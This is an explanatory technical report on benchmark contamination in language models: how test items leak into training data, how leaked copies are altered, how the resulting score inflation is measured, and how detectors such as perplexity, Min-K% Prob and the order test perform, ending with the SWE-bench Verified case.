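# Benchmark contamination and the effects of data perturbation on evaluation scores

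## Benchmark contamination and the ways a leaked test item can be altered

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a test question with a known answer, and a rule for scoring a model's responses. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, and developers report the percentage a model answers correctly as a measure of its broad knowledge. Benchmark contamination occurs when items, or material made from them, enter a model's training data. The model may then answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on questions that were not in its training data.

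The standard protection is to keep training data and test data apart. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to one trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the test part. The split matters because a score on those 14,042 questions is useful only if it predicts performance on similar questions, and a score from memorized answers does not. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who cannot be told apart by score alone because both get 92%, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key.

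Hardt observes that practitioners put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away. Language models now train on huge scrapes of the internet.

### How test items get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test items get into training data. Crawlers pick up benchmark files from public repositories. Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions also contain test items. Instruction-tuning sets, the question-and-answer collections that developers use in a later stage of training, sometimes include benchmark-like material. Some developers add test items deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard.

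Contamination can happen without intent. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly people copy a new benchmark into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, so that even a benchmark with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for example through text that another model generated. The text-search project *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found heavy overlap with DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, for 27.7% of the entries in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. A single unfiltered crawl from January 2025 overlapped less with most benchmarks, probably because DCLM-baseline is larger and draws on a decade of crawls.

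Even careful teams can contaminate their training data by accident. The developers of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, used standard filters to remove test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) still found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one of the model's later training stages. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

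*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the most blatant recent case. Given one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four test problems in order, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original file. Over many such runs, the model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 85.4% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Such output is about the strongest evidence of exposure available, but it does not show whether somebody added the files deliberately or nobody filtered them out.

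One response to contamination is to return to withholding test data from developers. The US standards agency NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### A definition, and leaks as functions

The field has no agreed definition of contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) offer a workable one in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They define contamination as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct label (the official answer) of at least one item in the test set. This definition is broad enough to include a text that only rules out two of the four options for a single item.

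The definition also does not specify how much the score changes. Singh (2026) argues in *LeakScale* that contamination and its effect on the score must be separated, because a model can train on an item without answering it any differently, while a short hint can change the model's answers without leaving an obvious textual match for an auditor to find.

Palavalli and colleagues write the test set as D, a list of inputs paired with their correct answers. The contaminated part of the training data is f(D) for some function f. If the items leak word for word, f leaves D unchanged. Otherwise, f is a chain of simpler functions, some acting on the test set as a whole and some on each item.

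Two functions act on the whole set. Selection determines which items leak, as when half of ZebraLogic appeared in Olmo's data. Distribution determines whether the leaked items appear together in one file or are scattered among unrelated documents, such as a blog post containing a single solution. ERNIE reproduced HumanEval items in their original order, which suggests that they appeared together in its data.

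The item-level functions are masking, noising and augmenting. Masking removes part of the item, such as the question or the wrong options. Noising changes its content or form, and augmenting adds material to it. A single leak can combine several functions. For example, a website that takes a hundred items, translates them into French and drops the wrong options has applied selection, then noising, then masking.

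"Noising" covers two kinds of change, which this report names separately. *Answer noise* replaces the official answer with a wrong, inexact, machine-written or random one. *Rewording* changes the wording, language or surface details but keeps what is needed to solve the item. The two should affect a model very differently, because training on a translated question with the right answer still teaches the model that answer, while training on an intact question with the wrong answer teaches it a mistake.

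### One question and its altered copies

Suppose a benchmark contains this item:

Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Correct answer: B.

The table gives versions of it that might appear in training data.

| Form of the copy | Text in the training data |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: B. Mercury |
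| Masked, wrong options removed | Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? Answer: Mercury |
| Masked, question removed | A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: B. Mercury |
| Answer noise (wrong answer) | Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: D. Mars |
| Reworded | Which of these planets has the shortest year? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: B. Mercury |
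| Augmented with distractors | Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. E. Saturn. F. Neptune. Answer: B. Mercury |
| Augmented with irrelevant context | The town library bought forty new chairs in spring. Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: B. Mercury |

An exact copy may differ from the original only in formatting. The remaining rows are all altered copies. A distractor is a wrong option, so the original has three distractors and the augmented version has five.

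The masked copy could still help a model on the test, even without its question. The test lists the same four planets in the same order, so a model could learn to associate "Mercury" with that list without learning anything about orbits.

The wrong-answer row fits the definition poorly. If every copy in the training data ends in "Mars", no signal for the correct label has leaked, so on a strict reading the item is not contaminated. In practice, answer noise is usually partial. A leaked file with machine-written answers will have many of them right, and those items are contaminated. An inexact answer ("the innermost planet") also gives some signal for the correct label.

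### What lies outside the definition

Palavalli and colleagues exclude three things that raise scores without any leak. The most obvious is general language ability. To answer the planet question, a model has to know what "orbit" and "least" mean, which it learns from ordinary text.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to disregard because its effects are so large. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models and found that, at equal training compute, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they trained every model a little further on the same task-specific data, the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. They attribute the newer models' advantage mostly to more practice with that kind of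 question, and they regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

Some definitions of contamination are broader. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes "domain-level contamination", in which the training items merely come from the same distribution as the test items, for example the other half of a random split. Angulo and colleagues likewise have a "distributional" type, for new items built on templates that the training data already covers well. This is a reasonable concern because a model trained heavily on one template can score well without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. But so broad a definition groups practice on similar items with exposure to the test items themselves, and the two call for different remedies. The narrower definition excludes practice, so its effect can be measured separately.

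The third exclusion is *transductive learning*, which means training on the test inputs without their answers. Wang and Heckel (2026) do this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Their method first trains a model on a single question with its answer, to teach the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer, so this step doesn't use the official answers. To test whether the model gains from seeing the questions it will be scored on, Wang and Heckel trained on a random half of MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and tested on both halves. Across models, scores on the held-out half were only slightly lower. This result covers one benchmark and one training method, but it supports treating training on questions without answers as practice.

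Two cases test the boundary.

A leaked answer key without questions, such as "1. D, 2. A, 3. B", is an extreme case of masking. It is a function of the test set and holds only correct labels, so it meets the definition of contamination. It can help a model only if the test prompt contains something that points to the right line of the key. Singh built 2,048 programming tasks that met this condition. Each displayed a unique code and four options, and nothing in the task revealed which option was correct. Models trained on the link from code to correct option scored between 28% and 36%, while models without that training stayed at the 25% expected from guessing. A key can therefore help when the items carry identifiers. The planet question has none, so a bare "3. B" would probably not change the model's answer to it.

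The other case is an astronomy textbook with the sentence "Mercury circles the Sun in 88 days, faster than any other planet." The sentence fully reveals the answer but wasn't derived from the test, so whether it counts as contamination depends partly on the word "leakage" in the definition. Angulo and colleagues offer a clearer rule, under which an exposure counts as a leak of the item only if holding out the benchmark would have prevented it. Holding out the benchmark would have prevented exposure to the answer key but not to the textbook, and a knowledge test is meant to reward learning such facts from books.

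Angulo and colleagues argue, however, that training on a textbook can be harmful or harmless depending on what the score is meant to measure. They describe a private genetics benchmark whose authors wrote the items from published case reports. If the test is supposed to measure reasoning from evidence, but the model has simply absorbed the reports, the score is misleading even though no item leaked. They call this derivative contamination. They also count answers that a model finds during the test, such as by searching the web, as contamination. Those answers never pass through training, so the evaluator has to address the problem by changing how the test is run.

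### Altered copies and altered tests

An evaluator can also make any alteration in the table to the test instead of the training data. For example, they can reword the planet question, add Saturn and Neptune as options, or put the text about the library's chairs before it. This is called a *test-time perturbation*, and it is a different experiment even if the edited text is identical to an altered copy in the training data.

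With an altered copy, the model trains on the reworded question "Which of these planets has the shortest year?" and is tested on the original. A high score means that the leak still helped the model despite the rewording. With a test-time perturbation, the model trains on the original and is tested on the "shortest year" version. A low score may then mean that the model had memorised the original wording, or that the new version is harder.

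Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, define terms for the second kind of experiment. They call the situation "clean" when an uncontaminated model takes the original test, "contaminated" when a contaminated model takes it, and "mitigated" when the contaminated model takes an updated test. They examined 20 ways of updating a test, including replacing words with synonyms, translating the text, and adding irrelevant context or extra wrong options. Their design also includes testing the uncontaminated model on the updated test, which is necessary to determine whether the update itself changed the difficulty.

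Singh's experiment kept the training records the same and varied only the test. Singh posed each task in its original form, as a paraphrase, and with a restructured database or programming interface. The advantage from exposure averaged 6.3 points on both the original and the paraphrase, and 4.1 points on the restructured version.

### Inflation and its leak-specific part

*Inflation* is the rise in score that comes with the leaked items, in percentage points:

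Inflation = (score of the model trained with the leaked items) − (score of the same model trained without them)

The second term is harder to obtain because it requires training the model twice. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of Hubble models. Both were trained on the same English text in the same way, but one also received items from five benchmarks, with up to 256 copies of each item. Outsiders have no such pair for a commercial model, so they use a *reference model*, a comparable model that they believe has not seen the test items.

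*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a simpler calculation, recomputing each score with every detected leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries falls from 85.17 to 68.55, and its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66. These drops can be far larger than the inflation from the leaked items, because a capable model would have solved many of them without having seen them.

Inflation itself still mixes two effects. A model that trains on leaked planet questions picks up their answers, and it also gets practice at four-option astronomy questions. An *in-domain control*, a model trained on similar items that are not in the test set, gets only the practice. Hence:

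Leak-specific part = (score of the model trained with the leaked items) − (score of the in-domain control)

What remains of the inflation, the control's score minus the clean model's, is the effect of practice.

Singh's design measures the leak-specific part of a score gain directly. Two copies of a model each trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so each copy served as the control for the other's half. On database tasks, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 35.67% with exposure and 25.01% without, a leak-specific gain of 10.66 points. The smallest of the four effects was 3.22 points, for Mistral 7B on the same tasks. Practice contributed almost nothing because it could not reveal an arbitrary answer.

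On ordinary benchmarks, practice can matter much more. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of a benchmark, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. The gain on the copied half is inflation. Practice on similar items produces the gain on the other half, so that gain can substitute for the control's.

| Benchmark | Gain on copied half (points) | Gain on other half (points) | Leak-specific part (points) |
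|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

Both gains in the ZebraLogic row are too low if the starting Olmo 3 model had already trained on the faulty data file, because its "clean" score would then be too high.

In the MuSR row, the second formula attributes all twenty points of inflation to practice, although the practice material was the test itself. Spiesberger and colleagues found that gains of this sort mostly do not carry over to related benchmarks. They call these gains "shallow generalization" and treat them as a distortion of the score. Wei and colleagues instead assume, for their own correction method, that any spillover from leaked items to others is part of generalization and needs no correction. The second formula follows the same assumption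 by subtracting the in-domain control. It isolates what a model gained from having the answers to particular items, so the result can be zero for a model whose score would still mislead a buyer.

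## How detectors find exact copies of test items

Calculating how much leaked test items inflate a score requires knowing which items leaked. Developers can search the training data for them. Outsiders usually have only the model, so they must infer from its output what it was trained on, which is called membership inference. Exact copies are the easiest case for both groups because they know the exact wording to look for.

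### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For a test item x,

Overlap(x) = (n-grams of x that occur in the training data) / (all n-grams of x)

Developers use different values of n and tolerate different amounts of overlap. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) lists several of their rules. OpenAI's GPT-3 team counted an item as contaminated if it shared a single 13-gram with the training data. Google's PaLM team required 70% of the item's 8-grams to match. Meta's Llama 2 team marked individual tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes, as contaminated if they were in a matching run of more than ten tokens.

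For GPT-4, OpenAI compared characters instead of words. It removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each test item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. If an item was shorter than 50 characters, OpenAI searched for the whole item.

The planet question shows why such details matter. "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?" has only 10 words, so it can't contain a 13-gram. With its four lettered options, it has 18 words, counting each option's letter as a word, and therefore six 13-grams. A detector could find an exact copy by matching any of them.

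These rules assume that two texts rarely share such a long sequence by chance. But a match doesn't always mean that the test items leaked. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so it matches any training set that includes Wikipedia, even one without SQuAD's questions and answers. Overlap filters also miss semantic duplicates, which ask for the same thing in different words.

Embedding search is meant to catch some of those. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The auditor then measures the angle between the vector u of a test item and the vector v of a training text:

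Similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical texts score 1. The method assumes that texts close together in this space share content, which is true of exact copies. Lower scores are harder to interpret. For example, a question about the shortest orbit and one about the longest may lie very close together even though their answers differ.

An auditor can use an embedding search to find the few training texts nearest to each test item, then ask a language model whether they contain the same problem. The search has to come first because having a model compare every MMLU question with billions of documents would take too much compute. The result depends on the model's accuracy, and a leaked copy that the search ranks too low never gets checked. Exact copies don't require this method, because a plain text search finds them.

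### Measuring how well the model predicts an item

Without the training data, an auditor can check whether the model predicts the item suspiciously well. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of N tokens:

Perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

It equals 1 for a text that the model predicts with certainty and rises as the text becomes harder to predict. The table gives invented probabilities for the planet question under two models, one of which was trained on that question. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

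| Word | Model that did not train on the item | Model that did |
|---|---|---|
| Which | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| planet | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| takes | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| least | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| time | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| to | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| orbit | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Sun | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The perplexity is 5.8 for the first model and 2.6 for the second. An auditor who flags low perplexity assumes that training on the text caused it, but a sentence full of stock phrases also has low perplexity.

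Shi and colleagues proposed Min-K% Prob to reduce this problem. They assume that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their method keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least probable tokens

The value that worked best in their trials was k = 20, which here means two words out of ten. For the first model they are "least" and "planet":

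(log 0.01 + log 0.02) / 2 = (−4.61 − 3.91) / 2 = −4.26

For the second they are "Which" and "planet":

(log 0.05 + log 0.10) / 2 = (−3.00 − 2.30) / 2 = −2.65

With a threshold of −3.5, the auditor would flag the item for the second model only. The auditor has to set this threshold using texts whose status is already known.

Min-K% Prob has the same weakness as perplexity in a milder form. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to flag unseen texts that consist of common words. A later variant, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's probability based on the probabilities of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, but these are not available for many commercial models.

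A reference model offers another correction. The auditor subtracts its average log-probability from the suspect model's:

Difference(x) = average log p under the suspect model − average log p under the reference model

If the first model in the table serves as the reference for the second, the difference is −0.94 − (−1.77) = 0.83. A stock phrase is easy for both models to predict, so its difference is small. The method assumes that the reference has not trained on the item and is otherwise comparable to the suspect model. If the reference has also trained on the item, the difference shrinks. If the suspect is a better model overall, the difference grows for every text, leaked or not. Shi and colleagues used smaller models trained on the same data as the suspects, and found no improvement over plain perplexity.

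### AUROC and the cost of a false accusation

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random seen item above a random unseen one. Suppose three seen items have Min-K% scores of −2.1, −2.6 and −3.9, and three unseen items have −2.4, −4.0 and −4.5. The seen item scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

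Identifying which items leaked is harder because the auditor must set a threshold. The highest score among the unseen items in this example is −2.4. To avoid wrongly flagging that item, the auditor must set the threshold above −2.4, which catches only one of the three leaked items.

The false positive rate is the share of unseen items that the auditor flags as leaked, and the true positive rate is the share of leaked items that it flags. Papers often fix the false positive rate at 5% and report the true positive rate.

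Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. They counted articles written before 2017 as seen in training and those about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. The method averaged an AUROC of 72% across five models, against 67% for perplexity. But the old and new articles also differ in the dates and names they contain, and a detector could use these to separate the two groups without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

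A second experiment comes closer to a benchmark audit. The researchers inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks into ordinary web text, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the mixture once, and compared those items with 200 others from the same benchmarks. Min-K% Prob averaged an AUROC of 86%, and perplexity averaged 84%. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the rate was one tenth as large, the AUROC of Min-K% Prob fell from 91% to 64% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and from 74% to 56% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

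Detectors typically have AUROCs between 60% and 70% on real pretraining data, and they identify very few of the seen texts when the false positive rate is kept low. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared eight detectors on WikiMIA in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 64.5%, clearly better than guessing, but it caught only 12.2% of the seen texts at a 5% false positive rate.

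At those rates, an auditor checking a benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of which leaked, would flag about 12 leaked items and 45 unseen ones, so nearly four in five flags would be false. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the same threshold would flag about 700 items for a model that had trained on none of them. A detector can earn a high AUROC by correctly ranking items with middling scores, but the flagged items are those with the most extreme scores, where leaked items are mixed with unseen ones that any good model would predict.

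The detector that Ke and colleagues proposed in September 2026, Energy Transfer Detection (ETD), is aimed at those predictable unseen texts. It weighs each token's surprise against the model's uncertainty at that point:

ETD(x) = average of [ −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − λ × hᵢ ]

Here hᵢ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and λ is 0.5 by default. The average covers only the first occurrence of each token, because repeats are easy to predict. A low score suggests that the model was trained on the text. A correct prediction is stronger evidence of training when many words would fit, so predicting "Sun" after "orbit the" is weak evidence because hardly any other word would fit.

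Ke and colleagues tested ETD on five open models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. The second benchmark in the table splits posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange by date.

| Test set and detector | AUROC (%) | True positive rate at 5% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, perplexity | 64.5 | 12.2 |
| WikiMIA, Min-K% Prob | 67.6 | 17.0 |
| WikiMIA, ETD | 69.6 | 22.0 |
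| Stack Exchange, perplexity | 58.9 | 9.3 |
| Stack Exchange, Min-K% Prob | 59.3 | 10.9 |
| Stack Exchange, ETD | 62.8 | 14.4 |

ETD is the best detector on both sets, but it is still far from reliable enough to judge single items. In the benchmark with 100 leaked items out of 1,000, it would catch 22 of the leaked items and again wrongly flag 45 clean ones.

Contamination is easier to detect across a whole benchmark than in a single item. If all 1,000 items leaked, a perplexity test would flag about 122 of them, compared with about 50, give or take 7, for a model that had seen none. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, even though the auditor couldn't tell which flags were correct. But the auditor must know that the false positive rate is 5% for this kind of text. Measuring that rate requires similar items that the model hasn't seen, and these may not exist for a public benchmark.

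### The order test

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) make up for the missing control group by using the benchmark itself in shuffled order.

The test assumes that the items are *exchangeable*, meaning that no order is more natural than another. A model that never trained on the file should then not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that memorised the file may do so, because it assigns item 18 a higher probability when it follows item 17.

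In the simplest version, the auditor joins all the items into one text, records its probability under the model, and repeats this for m random shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns a higher probability to 4 of 999 shuffles than to the published order, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A clean model would produce a value that low only once in 200 audits. No other detector described here guarantees a limit on its false positive rate. However, 999 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.001, so strong evidence requires more shuffles and a great deal of computing.

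Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second version. They split the file into shards, blocks of neighbouring items, and shuffle within each one. For shard i they compute

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of sᵢ over all the shards is above zero. The published order only has to beat the average shuffle, fairly consistently, rather than nearly every shuffle.

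The test's sensitivity was measured on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For every set that appeared ten or more times, p was below one in a billion. In a further run, the practical detection limit was about four copies.

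An audit of open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the easier part of ARC, and Oren and colleagues regard it as borderline because they ran so many tests. The test misses single copies, so these results make heavy duplication unlikely but don't rule out contamination.

The test's weak point is its assumption that benchmark items are exchangeable. It flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2 on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, but neither model can have memorised them, because BioMedLM trained only on biomedical papers and GPT-2 is older than MMLU. Presumably the items in those files follow some order that any model can pick up. Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files and asked benchmark creators to shuffle their items before publishing them and to state that they have done so.

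The same problem may affect the results of *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation that applied the test to models with 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. One of the flagged datasets, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on the dataset.

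The order test also requires the leaked items to appear in the same order as in the benchmark file. A model could learn a hundred answers from a hundred blog posts, each containing one test item, without learning the order of the items in the file.

### Near-identical outputs

The model-side tests described so far all require probabilities, which many providers withhold. CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the text a model generates. It assumes that a model that has memorised an answer will keep producing it even when the sampling settings encourage variety.

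Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, sets out the steps. The auditor gives the model a test question and records one greedy output, in which the model always picks its most probable token. The auditor then draws 50 outputs with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.8, and cuts all of them to at most 100 tokens. The edit distance between two outputs is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Then

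Peak(x) = share of the 50 samples whose edit distance from the greedy output is at most 0.05 × l

where l is the length of the longest output. For outputs of 100 tokens, a sample counts as near-identical if it differs by five tokens or fewer. Dong and colleagues flag an item when the peak exceeds 0.01, so a single near-identical sample out of 50 is enough.

They reported good results for CDD on models with 7 billion parameters. Sela tested it on models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, after training them on known copies of items from GSM8K, HumanEval and the competition problems of MATH. Some runs updated all of a model's weights, while others used LoRA, which uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of GSM8K items that each detector classified correctly for the largest model after three passes through the data. Guessing would give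 50%.

| Training method | Copies of each item | CDD (%) | Perplexity (%) | Min-K% Prob (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA | 10 | 51 | 78 | 77 |
| Large LoRA | 1 | 50 | 75 | 74 |
| Large LoRA | 5 | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| Large LoRA | 10 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| All weights | 5 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| All weights | 10 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

CDD worked only once the model had memorised items word for word. Before that point, the model's training loss fell as it learned from the copies, but it still phrased its answers differently each time. With one copy of each item, CDD's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% on all three benchmarks, and changing its settings did not help. Training the small LoRA on ten copies of each item for 20 passes instead of three raised CDD's accuracy to 92%.

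Sela chose each detector's threshold on the same items used for scoring, so an auditor should expect lower figures in practice, perhaps most of all for perplexity. CDD failed even with this advantage, which makes its failure more convincing. Tests on models of this size can't show whether large models pass the memorisation point after one or two accidental copies.

### Models after post-training

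Most models that people use have gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, suit users' preferences or reason step by step. This training changes how the model writes, and therefore what a detector measures.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, measured how much post-training weakens VeilProbe, a detector that trains a classifier on features of a text and the model's response to it. On book excerpts, its AUROC was 93.6% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 88.8% for the post-trained version. The true positive rate at 5% false positives fell further, from 68.2% to 53.6%. Assistant-style replies had raised the detector's scores for unseen texts.

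Their remedy, published in August 2026, starts with texts that the model can't have trained on. The auditor presents each text in ten ways, for example with "Answer" or "Summary" in front, and keeps the three that raise the false scores most. Feature changes that recur across these three probably come from style, so the method shrinks them and retrains the classifier.

Yang and colleagues tried this with two detectors, three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four collections of books, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Results improved in all 24 combinations, by an average of 2.1 points of AUROC and 7.0 points of true positive rate. In the VeilProbe example, the true positive rate rose to 68.6%, close to its level before post-training, and the AUROC recovered to 91.7%. The texts used for the correction remained in the pool used for scoring, which may inflate these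 gains. None of the four collections consists of benchmark items.

Reinforcement learning is a particular worry. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that using it later in training can weaken detectors' signals while the inflated scores remain.

The method in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) holds up better. It has a model predict the next token at chosen points in a document, first with the document alone and then with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts should help the model predict an unfamiliar text, but with a memorised text they are more likely to disturb a prediction that was already right. The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In one patent document from a small model's training data, the extracts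 spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2, giving a score of 11/13, or 85%. In a patent from 2025, they spoiled 1 and corrected 10, giving 9%.

Lau and colleagues applied this to 11 base models with known training data. They scored whole datasets rather than single texts, using 100 documents from each dataset and 16 points in each document. The method reached an AUROC of 95.2% and a true positive rate of 89.3% at 5% false positives. On the same task, Min-K% Prob reached 59.9% and 13.4%, although it uses probabilities and the new method does not. After post-training, the AUROC fell for only one of the models they checked, from 91.0% to 85.9%.

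This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because VeilProbe works from a response in the model's own style, while Lau and colleagues make the model continue the original document one token at a time, which leaves little room for style.

The 95.2% may partly reflect differences between the datasets, because the unseen ones were newer than the seen ones and sometimes of another kind. An unseen text may also score higher merely because it is easy to predict. Extracts can only spoil predictions that were right to begin with, and an easy text has more of those.

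The method gave no usable results on commercial models. Two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at about 1% of points. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had probably trained on scored close to material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models. A contaminated model could also produce this result, because if it already predicts nearly every token of MMLU correctly, the extracts can change few of its predictions.

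*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, April 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers ran four text-only tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, the model has to fill in a missing name, and in another it has to pick the original passage from among paraphrases. All four tests had an AUROC of about 50%. The test material may partly explain the failure. The researchers had to assume that the models had trained on papers and Wikipedia articles from 2020, and their "unseen" Wikipedia texts were 2025 versions of the same articles, which may share many sentences with versions the models did train on.

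### The SWE-bench Verified case

Auditors can still check frontier models for recited answers like those that exposed ERNIE. Such answers were part of the reason OpenAI abandoned a benchmark it had helped build.

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. It must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke. The reference answer is the *gold patch*, the change the programmers made. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models.

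By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) traces the problem to faulty tests and contamination.

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. To pass one task from the code checker pylint, a solution had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer would have had to guess. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

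The first signs of contamination came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that its description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then widened its check by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per task to try different prompts. One judge model rated how much the questioned model's replies revealed, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Staff then read those conversations.

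All three models had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task description and produced the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the fragment did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another patch changed and quoted one of its code comments word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and reproduced details of the description and the patch, including line numbers.

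As with ERNIE, the output does not show how the material got into the training data. The gold patches are part of public projects that model developers use as training data anyway, and each task identifier contains the number of the original code change. A model could have learned the patch from Django without training on a SWE-bench file, which Angulo and colleagues would call derivative contamination.

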